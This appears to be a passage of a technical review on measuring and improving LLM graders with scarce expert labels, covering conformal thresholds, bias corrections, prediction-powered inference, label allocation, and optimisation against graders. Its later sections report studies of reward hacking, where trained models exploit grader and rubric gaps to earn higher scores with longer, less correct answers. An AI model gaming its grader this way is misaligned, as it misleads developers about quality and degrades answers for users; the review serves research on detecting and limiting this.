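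Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested group thresholds on language models answering multiple-choice questions. A single threshold exceeded the 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. Their method arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as subject and then difficulty, and applies a Bonferroni correction. With two of the three models on the ARC Challenge benchmark, it never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it either abstained on every question or, with Llama, still slightly exceeded the limit.

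Small groups are a problem for this method. With five groups and a total δ of 0.1, each group needs at least 38 accepted cases, even with no errors, to certify 90% agreement. If a group is too small, the method uses a broader group's threshold for its cases, so the guarantee again holds only on average across the broader group. For a grader, it would be safer to escalate every case in the small group.

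*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends group guarantees to overlapping groups, such as long answers and answers in Swahili. The developer must still list the groups beforehand. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also found that the resulting prediction sets were much larger than necessary.

### When the inputs change

All these methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Some changes do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of models and tested it on answers from others, and it still met the target in more than 90% of runs, though the questions came from the same source. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated on RewardBench and tested on the harder MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the error rate among accepted verdicts rose from the promised 10% to 15–20%.

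If only the mix of groups changes, the developer can reweight the calibration cases. Suppose answers with doses rise from 6% to 15% of accepted cases in the example. Each calibration case with a dose gets a weight of 15/6 = 2.5, and each other case gets 85/94 ≈ 0.90. The weighted disagreement rate is (21 × 2.5 + 19 × 0.90) / 500 ≈ 14%, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds and the developer needs a stricter threshold.

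Reweighting needs no new expert labels, but it relies on three assumptions. The groups must capture every relevant change, each group must already appear in the calibration set, and the error rate within each group must have stayed the same. A novelty score can screen out inputs that fit no known group. The last assumption is harder to protect. It would fail if a new AI system wrote answers that were harder for the grader to judge, as Singh and colleagues found when they tested judges on answers from newer models.

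*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives guarantees when group proportions shift, but the new proportions are estimates. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, allow for that uncertainty by keeping in the prediction set every label that any plausible set of weights would keep. They tested this on yes-or-no labels, aiming for 90% of prediction sets to contain the correct label. A prediction set containing both labels amounts to abstaining.

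| Type of shift | Method | Sets containing the correct label | Shifts below 90% (of 336) | Average set size (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial change of mix | No weighting | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 |
| Artificial change of mix | CS-WCP | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 |
| Change of task | No weighting | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| Change of task | CS-WCP | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

The extra protection came mostly from abstaining more. On the artificial shifts, an unweighted method with a stricter setting did almost as well, with 16 shortfalls and the same average set size. After a change of task, the average set size was 1.87, so the method gave a definite answer in only about one case in eight.

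Shihab and Afrin also prove that better weights cannot entirely remove this drawback. If the error rate within groups can change in any way, a method that guarantees 90% without new labels must return sets averaging at least 1.8 out of 2. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring for drift and recalibrating once it passes a preset limit. It describes recalibration as cheap because the judge needs no retraining, but the developer still has to pay experts to judge some new cases.

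## Where should the next expert judgement be spent?

A developer might want another expert verdict to estimate an average, such as the share of a system's outputs that experts would pass. They might also want to find kinds of input on which the grader fails unnoticed, or to improve the grader. Each aim calls for labelling different outputs. Randomly chosen outputs are good for estimating an average, but the grader is already right about most of them, so they reveal few failures and do little to improve it. Hard cases reveal more failures but give a misleading estimate of the average.

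### Correcting an average for the grader's errors

Suppose a judge passes a share p of a system's outputs, and experts would pass a share θ. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of expert-passed outputs that the judge also passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of expert-failed outputs that it also fails. The judge's passes are made up of correct passes and wrong ones:

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

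Solving for θ gives the correction that Agnoli and colleagues applied to HallOumi:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 70% of outputs, the true pass rate is 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 71%. If its specificity is 0.5 instead, the true pass rate is 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%, so the observed rate is 20 points too high. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes the same share of outputs whatever their quality, and no correction is possible.

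The direction of the bias depends on the system's true pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge overrates systems whose true pass rate is below 75% and underrates those above, so systems look more alike than they are.

A developer has to estimate both error rates from expert labels, and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 magnifies any mistake in those estimates. The table assumes unlimited judge verdicts, with error rates estimated from 100 outputs that experts passed and 100 that they failed. The last column uses only expert verdicts on 200 random outputs.

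| Specificity | True pass rate | 95% margin, corrected judge | 95% margin, experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 71% | ±6.8 points | ±6.3 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | ±14.3 points | ±6.9 points |

In both rows, the developer would have done better to have experts label a random sample and ignore the automated judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. Even at 90%, the corrected judge is more precise only for systems with a true pass rate between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

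*The RAT* (2026) evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, wrongly passed many outputs, and the paper similarly concludes that large numbers of such verdicts cannot replace even a modest number of human ones.

A developer who does use the correction can make it more precise by choosing how many passed and failed outputs to include in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of failed to passed outputs of about

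(1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)).

For the judge with a specificity of 0.8, this is 0.43 × 1.41 ≈ 0.61, or about 75 failed and 125 passed outputs out of 200. But nobody knows which outputs experts will fail until the experts have judged them. Selecting outputs that the judge failed would bring in more true failures but would also distort the estimated error rates unless the developer reweighted the results.

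### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the expert labels more directly. The developer runs the judge on a large set of N outputs, has experts judge a separate random sample of n, and runs the judge on that sample too. The estimate is

(average judge score on the N outputs) + (average of expert score − judge score on the n outputs).

The second term corrects for the judge's average error. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. In a sample of 200, experts pass 12 outputs that the judge failed and fail 20 that it passed. The average difference is (12 − 20) / 200 = −4 percentage points, so the estimated pass rate is 66%.

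The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge score) / N + Var(expert score − judge score) / n.

The first part is tiny when N is large, and the second is small when judge and expert scores move together. The method therefore gains most from a judge that closely tracks the experts, even if it is consistently too harsh or too lenient. If the judge tracks them badly, the estimate is less precise than one based on the experts' verdicts alone.

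A weighted version prevents this. It takes a share λ of the estimate above and a share 1 − λ of the plain expert average, with

λ = Cov(expert, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge)).

An uninformative judge gets a weight of zero. In the example, if the judge also passes 140 of the 200 sampled outputs, the weight λ is about 0.64. The 95% margin is ±6.6 points for the expert verdicts alone, ±5.6 for the plain version and ±5.1 for the weighted version. With the weighted version, the 200 expert labels give about the same precision as 330 expert labels would without the judge.

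Prediction-powered inference works even with an inaccurate judge, and it handles numerical scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts. It requires expert labels on a random sample from the same population as the large set. The same judge and prompt must be used on both sets, and the developer must not have tuned the judge on the sampled outputs.

### Which correction survives a change of inputs?

Developers often reuse old expert labels on a new batch of outputs, even though the new system may be better. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the sensitivity-specificity correction can handle this difference in quality.

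The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 55% of an old batch in which experts passed 50%, so its average error is +5 points. In a new batch where experts would pass 80%, it passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. Subtracting the old 5 points gives 71%, which is further from 80% than the judge's unadjusted 76%. The correction gives (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 80%, the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the correction was the only one of five estimators to stay unbiased when the true pass rate differed between the old and new data.

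The correction works only if the judge treats outputs of the same true quality in the same way in both batches. This fails if the judge's error rates vary by region and the mix of regions changes. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 everywhere, but its specificity is 0.9 for answers that do not state a drug dose and only 0.4 for those that do. If one in five of the failing answers in the old batch states a dose, the overall specificity is 0.8. If half of them do in the new batch, it is 0.65. With a true pass rate of 60%, the judge passes 68% of the new batch, and the correction based on the old specificity gives 69%. The developer would conclude that the judge's pass rate was about right, when it is eight points too high.

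Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting within each group, and then combining the results. Each group needs enough expert labels. In the group with doses, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is only 0.3, so the correction more than triples any error in the judge's pass rate. A random sample of expert labels from the new batch avoids the problem, because prediction-powered inference then measures the judge's average error on that batch, regardless of which regions the errors come from.

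### Restricting the judge's error rates

When expert labels are scarce, estimates of the judge's error rates can be very inaccurate, so Shen and colleagues keep these rates within ranges that the expert labels support. Their method jointly estimates the system's failure rate, the share of failures that the judge catches and the share of sound outputs that it wrongly fails. It chooses the values that make both the expert-labelled data and the larger set of judge verdicts most probable, within the limits on the two judge rates.

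By default these are 75% credible intervals. If experts found four failures and the judge caught three, the interval for the catch rate runs from about 44% to 87%. More labels narrow the range.

The restriction reduces random variation but adds some bias. On a set of toxic comments and a set of possibly unsafe chatbot answers, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A stratified version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates a separate rate for each group. It lowered the error by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the chatbot answers. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels.

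Wrong limits on the judge's error rates matter more as data accumulates, because random variation shrinks while the bias remains. Shen and colleagues prove this for fixed error rates, but not for the ranges they use in practice. They also show that if a system fails 5% of the time, a small error in the judge's assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in its assumed catch rate, because there are 19 sound outputs for every faulty one. Expert verdicts on sound outputs are therefore valuable for estimating a low failure rate, although they reveal little about what the failures look like.

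The stratified version shows only how error rates differ between levels of the judge's confidence. If the judge is confidently wrong about drug doses, those errors fall in the same group as its confident correct verdicts.

### The factor-of-two limit

By the earlier formula for a judge's gain, even with unlimited judge verdicts, each expert label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels collected without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between judge and expert. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that no unbiased method can beat this ceiling, and that the ceiling is at most two if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. Such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels the developer needs.

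An example with pass-or-fail verdicts shows where the limit comes from. Suppose experts would pass 900 of a model's 1,000 outputs and the judge is wrong about 100 of the 1,000, so the model and the judge are each 90% accurate. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 failures and wrongly fails 100 sound outputs. Half of its "fail" verdicts are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 failures and wrongly fails 50 sound outputs, each label is worth only 1.25. As the model improves and the judge's accuracy keeps pace, the best-case value rises towards two but never reaches it.

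Expert labels are still needed when a judge has high agreement with experts. A judge that agrees with experts on 95% of outputs can still score one model five points too high and another five points too low, and can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and marks other models by whether they give the same answers. Models A and B both get all of those questions right, plus another 5% for A and 15% for B. The judge marks a model wrong wherever the model is right and the judge is not, so it scores A at 95% and B at 85%, when their true scores are 85% and 95%. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the MMLU questions correctly, to mark ten leading models on that benchmark, and the resulting ranking was strongly distorted.

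In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, label savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when strong models judged much weaker ones. A judge can save less than a factor of two even when it is more accurate than the system it evaluates. In the example for prediction-powered inference, the judge agreed with experts on 84% of outputs and the system passed on 66%, yet each expert label was worth only about 1.66 labels used without the judge.

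The theorem applies to yes-or-no scores, and a somewhat weaker version applies to judges that give numerical scores. The theorem assumes the expert labels come from a random sample and the method is unbiased, so it does not directly limit methods that accept some bias, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, or designs that concentrate labels on certain groups.

The theorem also concerns an overall average. A developer can apply the same reasoning within a region by comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's accuracy there, and the savings can differ enormously between regions. Take the invented grader that agrees with experts on 96% of routine items and 56% of unusual ones, and suppose that experts pass half of each and that wrong passes and wrong fails are equally common. With the grader's help, one expert label is worth up to 6.5 labels on routine items and 1.01 on unusual ones. The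 grader therefore saves the most expert work where it is most reliable, and almost none where it fails. The theorem doesn't show how to find the regions where it fails or how to repair it.

### Dividing labels between groups

Once a developer has divided the inputs into groups, Neyman's rule shows how to allocate expert labels so that the overall average is as precise as possible. Each group gets a share proportional to

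N_h × σ_h,

where N_h is the number of items in group h and σ_h is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest within it. Large groups get more labels because they count for more in the average, and variable groups get more because a few labels describe them badly.

To estimate the invented grader's overall agreement with experts, the quantity is 1 for an agreement and 0 for a disagreement, so σ is √(a(1 − a)) for an agreement rate a. Routine items are 90% of the total and have a σ of √(0.96 × 0.04) ≈ 0.196. Unusual items are 10% and have a σ of √(0.56 × 0.44) ≈ 0.496. The unusual items' share is

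0.1 × 0.496 / (0.1 × 0.496 + 0.9 × 0.196) ≈ 22%.

The table compares three ways to divide 200 labels.

| Allocation | Routine labels | Unusual labels | Margin, overall agreement | Margin, agreement on unusual items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By group size | 180 | 20 | ±3.4 points | ±22 points |
| Neyman's rule | 156 | 44 | ±3.1 points | ±15 points |
| Equal precision in each group | 27 | 173 | ±6.7 points | ±7.4 points |

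Neyman's rule more than doubles the number of labels for unusual items, but it narrows the overall margin of error only slightly. A developer who wants to know how badly the grader does on unusual items should spend most of the labels on those items and accept a less precise average.

For prediction-powered inference, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between expert and judge scores. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a similar design, in which an LLM rates every item and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of evaluation where the LLM's ratings predict human ratings poorly. Kim also derives how many ratings of each type a study needs to detect a given effect.

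Neyman's rule requires σ, which is unknown before labelling starts, and estimating it from a small pilot sample can mislead. If the grader errs on 4% of routine items, a pilot of ten will show no errors about two times in three. The developer would then estimate σ as zero for routine items, give them no further labels under Neyman's rule, and never discover the mistake.

### Tests of active sampling

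Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a cheaper model to guess where the labels should go. Their aim is to estimate a larger model's accuracy on a benchmark, and the method works as follows:

1. The cheaper model answers every question ten times.
2. A program measures how much the answers differ in meaning and sorts the questions into five groups, one of which contains the questions with no variation at all.
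3. For each group, it computes the average share p_h of the ten answers that match the most common one.
4. Each group gets labels in proportion to N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75), with at least one label per group.
5. Within each group, the program picks questions at random, and the final estimate weights each group by its size.

The square root is never more than 0.5, so the added 0.75 keeps the allocation fairly even. A question in the least certain group is at most 1.25 / 0.75 ≈ 1.7 times as likely to receive a label as one in the most certain group. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5 in place of 0.75, and those from 0.5 to 1 worked about equally well.

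Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision, and 22.9% fewer on average. On MMLU-Redux, for example, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 randomly sampled ones. In a separate comparison on that benchmark, the method's mean squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, close to the 82.8% from allocating labels based on the true σ. Allocating labels by group size alone gave 91.4%.

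A more aggressive approach did not beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. It picked individual questions with a probability based on the cheaper model's uncertainty, then weighted each result by the inverse of that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. The method has trouble when the cheaper model is confident in an answer and the larger model is not. Such a question is unlikely to be picked, but if it is, its large weight can dominate the estimate.

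All the benchmarks had answer keys, and Liu and colleagues warn that open-ended outputs are harder. To use the method on a grader, a developer would also need an easily obtained signal of where the grader disagrees with experts. The obvious candidates are automated judges' confidence and their disagreement with each other, but both miss errors that every judge makes confidently.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a related problem in choosing which comparisons to show a judge when looking for the best few items in a set. When the analysis didn't model the judge's bias, a smarter choice of comparisons raised the share of the best items found only from 0.50 to 0.51 with 120 judge verdicts, because the added efficiency refined the wrong ranking. The study chose which judge verdicts to collect, not which expert labels, but expert labels are one way to learn about the bias.

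### Metric Match

A developer who wants one figure for how well a judge's scores correlate with experts' can try to choose a representative set of items. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other LLMs to do this:

1. The judge and several other LLMs score every item.
2. A program computes the average correlation between the judge and the other LLMs over all the items.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the developer can afford to label.
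4. It picks the subset in which that average correlation is closest to its value for the full set.
5. Experts score only this subset, and the developer reports the judge's correlation with them.

If the judge's average correlation with other LLMs is 0.70 over all items, a subset where it is 0.71 is preferable to one where it is 0.50. This assumes that a subset that is typical when the judge is compared with other LLMs is also typical when it is compared with people.

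Unell and colleagues tested a method for choosing which items to label, using five judges and 15 sets of human scores, including ratings of stories, summaries and medical texts. With 5 to 50 labelled items, the average error in the estimated correlation was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same error. In one medical example, the method needed 25 labels instead of 50. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, this would save $1,041.67.

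When results were averaged over 40 trials, Metric Match beat random selection in 83.8% of the combinations of judge, dataset and labelling budget. In single trials it won only 53.8% of the time, and a developer normally gets one trial. With 50 labels, it won slightly less than half of single trials on two of the four measures of agreement.

The method is badly suited to finding regions of failure because it selects a subset that resembles the whole, when finding failures requires unrepresentative subsets. If all the LLMs misread drug doses in the same way, their scores still correlate, and nothing leads the program to include more answers with doses.

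### Looking for failures that nothing has flagged

If experts label only the cases that some warning sign has flagged, they will not find the failures that the sign misses. Suppose a grader errs on half of the items in an unknown region that makes up 2% of the inputs, and no item in that region is flagged. A thousand labels on flagged items will find none of those errors. Experts therefore have to keep labelling some randomly sampled unflagged items, even when it seems wasteful.

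Finding the region's errors by labelling random inputs takes many labels, because only one input in a hundred, on average, would reveal one. A sample of 100 would miss them all 37% of the time, and the developer needs about 300 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is hard to tell from a single error what kind of input is responsible. Three errors might show a common feature, but a 95% chance of finding three requires about 630 labels.

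Spreading expert labels across clusters of similar inputs can help cover small regions. Suppose a region contains only 0.5% of the inputs but forms one of 50 clusters. A random sample of 200 inputs would include one from that region on average, while sampling four from each cluster, also 200 in total, would include four. This works only if the embedding used for clustering separates the region from everything else.

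If the developer records each item's chance of selection, the expert labels can be used both to find errors and to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the grader has judged 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are flagged. Experts check 50 flagged items and find 20 errors, then check 50 unflagged items and find two. The raw error rate is 22%, but weighting each group by its size gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%. The flagged items contain an estimated 400 errors and the unflagged ones 360, so sending every flagged item to experts would still miss nearly half of the errors. The estimate for unflagged items is very uncertain, because two errors in 50 are compatible with a rate from 0.5% to 14%. That uncertainty is a reason to use the next labels on unflagged items, even though each is less likely to reveal an error.

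### Labels that improve the grader

To improve a grader, a developer needs expert labels on the cases where they would change the grader's behaviour. The grader's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which cases those are. In *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026) divide a cheap model's expected loss into an aleatoric part, which comes from ambiguity or randomness in the task itself, and an epistemic part, which comes from what the model hasn't learned. Their system consults an expert only when the epistemic part is larger than the cost of asking. If the aleatoric part is large, the system can decline to answer or ask for clarification.

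Lail ranked items by epistemic uncertainty for the same reason. The approach requires data with several independent labels per input, and Peale and colleagues find little benefit over simpler rules when the two parts rise and fall together.

Once a region of error is confirmed, the most useful labels depend on the planned repair. Setting a separate threshold or correction for the region requires a random sample from within it. Changing the rubric may require only a few well-chosen cases, preferably with the expert's reasons, because a bare "fail" doesn't identify the missing criterion. Each additional label from a region also helps less, as happened when COMET was trained on biomedical judgements, so once a repair works, the next labels may be more useful elsewhere.

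Every repair changes the grader's error rates, so the developer has to estimate them again. The expert verdicts are still valid because they are about the outputs, not the grader. The developer can therefore run the repaired grader on the old random sample at almost no cost, as long as nobody used that sample to make the repair.

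## What happens when systems are optimised against the grader?

Developers also use graders to improve AI systems. They generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, or they use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Both methods favour good outputs, but they also favour outputs that the grader overrates, so a grader can become less reliable in use even if it hasn't changed.

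### The selection effect

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start from a simple case in which a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If both are normally distributed and the error averages zero, the expected true quality of an output with score s is

mean + (s − mean) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If true quality and grader error both have a variance of 1, on average half of a high score's excess over the mean reflects true quality. An output that scores 3 points above the mean is typically 1.5 points better than average. If the error variance is 4, only a fifth of the excess reflects true quality, or 0.6 points.

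The grader's error variance differs between regions, so selecting for high scores favours the regions where the grader is noisiest. In an invented example, a developer generates equal numbers of two kinds of answer, both with an average quality of 0 and a quality variance of 1, and keeps every answer that scores above 3.

| | Less noisy region | Noisier region |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance | 1 | 4 |
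| Share of answers kept | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Average score of kept answers | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Average true quality of kept answers | 1.75 | 0.8 |

About 84% of the kept answers come from the noisier region. On average, they score higher than the others but are less than half as good. The developer could correct the order by multiplying each score by the share of its region's score variation that reflects real quality, which is a fifth in the noisier region and a half in the other. Estimating those shares requires expert verdicts from both regions.

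Choosing the output with the highest score exploits both random and systematic errors in the grader. Training uses many examples, so random errors largely average out, but the model keeps earning reward for outputs the grader systematically overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as optimisation pressure building up on the bias.

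In the simple case, stronger selection still improves true quality, though by less than it raises the scores. Gao and colleagues attribute actual declines in quality mainly to outputs moving outside the range where the reward model was reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

### The 2022 experiments

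Gao and colleagues needed far more preference labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

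They tested reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which says how far a system's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. With d = √KL, the change in the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

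where α reflects the early gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The proxy score keeps rising, so it gives no warning. Best-of-n moves the outputs slowly, with a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, probably because it started out better, but exploited the proxy to about the same extent.

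The gold model cannot show what happens when people's labels differ from what they want, for instance because an answer only looks correct. It also shared an architecture with the proxy models, so they may have had some of the same errors, and exploiting those would not have lowered the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a grader, which theirs could not.

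Some newer methods train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

### What experts thought of an optimised model

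In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. A language model extracted ten criteria for each research goal from a published paper, and a frozen copy of the original Qwen model graded the plans. After training, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal.

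| Question | Experts preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Optimising against an LLM judge produced a real improvement, raising the average overall score from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But experts found the plans less feasible, although the grader was told to check that plans were efficient in cost and effort. Plans can get worse on a quality that the rubric covers if the grader judges that quality badly. In this case, the grader's efficiency scores rose during training, while those from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, fell.

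The experts saw only the version from training step 100. After about step 120, the grader's overall scores kept rising but Claude's scores no longer tracked them, and the plans gained superfluous detail. The study therefore shows that moderate optimisation can help, but it doesn't show how experts would have rated the later versions. Claude's scores are a rough guide at best, since agreement between the experts' preferences and those of a panel of three leading models, including Claude, was only κ = 0.297.

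*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained a reward model on preferences implied by professional edits and used it to choose among edited drafts. Expert writers agreed with the model's preferences 66% of the time. Agreement rose to only 72.2% when the model's scores differed by more than a point.

### Longer training, with models as the reference

Two studies from 2026 followed training for longer but measured quality with stronger models instead of experts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the grader that three leading models unanimously rejected.

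| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader mostly erred by giving credit for partly met criteria, for claims an answer only implied, and for related but different content. The strong grader made these mistakes about a seventh as often.

Training exploited gaps in the rubric even with the strong grader. On the medical questions, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

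The panel agreed reasonably well with medical and science experts on individual criteria, with a macro-F1 of about 0.8, but experts did not make the overall comparison. They might have penalised the extra length less than the models did, and Chatbot Arena's users probably would have too.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, the score GPT-4o-mini gave it on a separate test climbed to 72%, while the score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak. These declines could not come from a constant bias in Claude's grading, though they could come from grading errors that grow as the model's answers change.

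Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion earns reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, Claude's average score late in training was 2 points higher on the medical test and 7 points higher on the science test. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

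### Combining graders

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested ensembles in machine translation. They generated 128 translations of each text with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used automatic metrics to choose one. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

Translations chosen by a single metric were generally no better than Gemini's default output, and in four combinations of metric and language they were significantly worse. Other trained metrics still rated those four sets as significantly better, so checking with a different metric did not catch the problem. The metrics tended to give high scores to the same kinds of translation. In one example, two metrics gave a higher score to a fluent translation that described an item as out of stock, when the seller had only not shipped it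 yet.

Choosing by average rank across several metrics produced significantly better translations than the default. The most successful ensemble combined trained metrics with formulas that count matching words or characters. Methods this different probably share fewer errors. Only one person rated each translation, so the differences between individual ensembles are less certain.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why ensembles help only up to a point. If each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u, the average of J judges has error variance

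Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, the error that all judges share has a variance of 0.3, and each judge's independent error has a variance of 0.7. With one judge, on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean reflects true quality. Averaging the scores of five judges raises that share to 69%, but no number of judges can raise it above 77%.

Disagreement among the judges on a panel does not reveal the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, the judges' scores alone cannot identify this error, so the developer needs outside evidence such as expert verdicts.

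### Penalties for uncertainty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the principle of pessimism, which gives an output a lower reward when the reward model is uncertain about it. This counteracts the tendency of optimisation to favour outputs with noisy rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two versions for ensembles of reward models. One uses the lowest score, and the other uses the average score minus a multiple of the variance.

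If three reward models give an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.08. Subtracting the variance from the average leaves 0.62, so the answer ranks below one that all three models score at 0.65. Using the lowest score instead penalises the answer more heavily, but can also discourage good answers that one model underrates. If all three models wrongly give 0.9, neither method lowers the score.

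Earlier experiments that Afrin and Shihab summarise support this limited view. Ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, but errors shared by all the members remained. One ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

### Limits on distance and novelty flags

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty. A penalty can also prevent real improvement. When Goel and colleagues removed the penalty from the training of a smaller model, the share of criteria that Claude marked as met rose from 23.3% to 29.7%.

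Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Because the panel's scores defined that peak, the signal may miss a decline that only experts would notice.

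Novelty flags mark outputs that differ from those produced before training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses these outliers to detect reward hacking and to discourage it during training. But GPT-4 decided which responses counted as hacked, so the results do not show that the flag finds responses experts would reject. Mahmoud and colleagues found that grader mistakes grew in number during training while the mix of mistakes barely changed, so a novelty flag may miss a familiar mistake that is becoming more common.

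### Fresh expert labels

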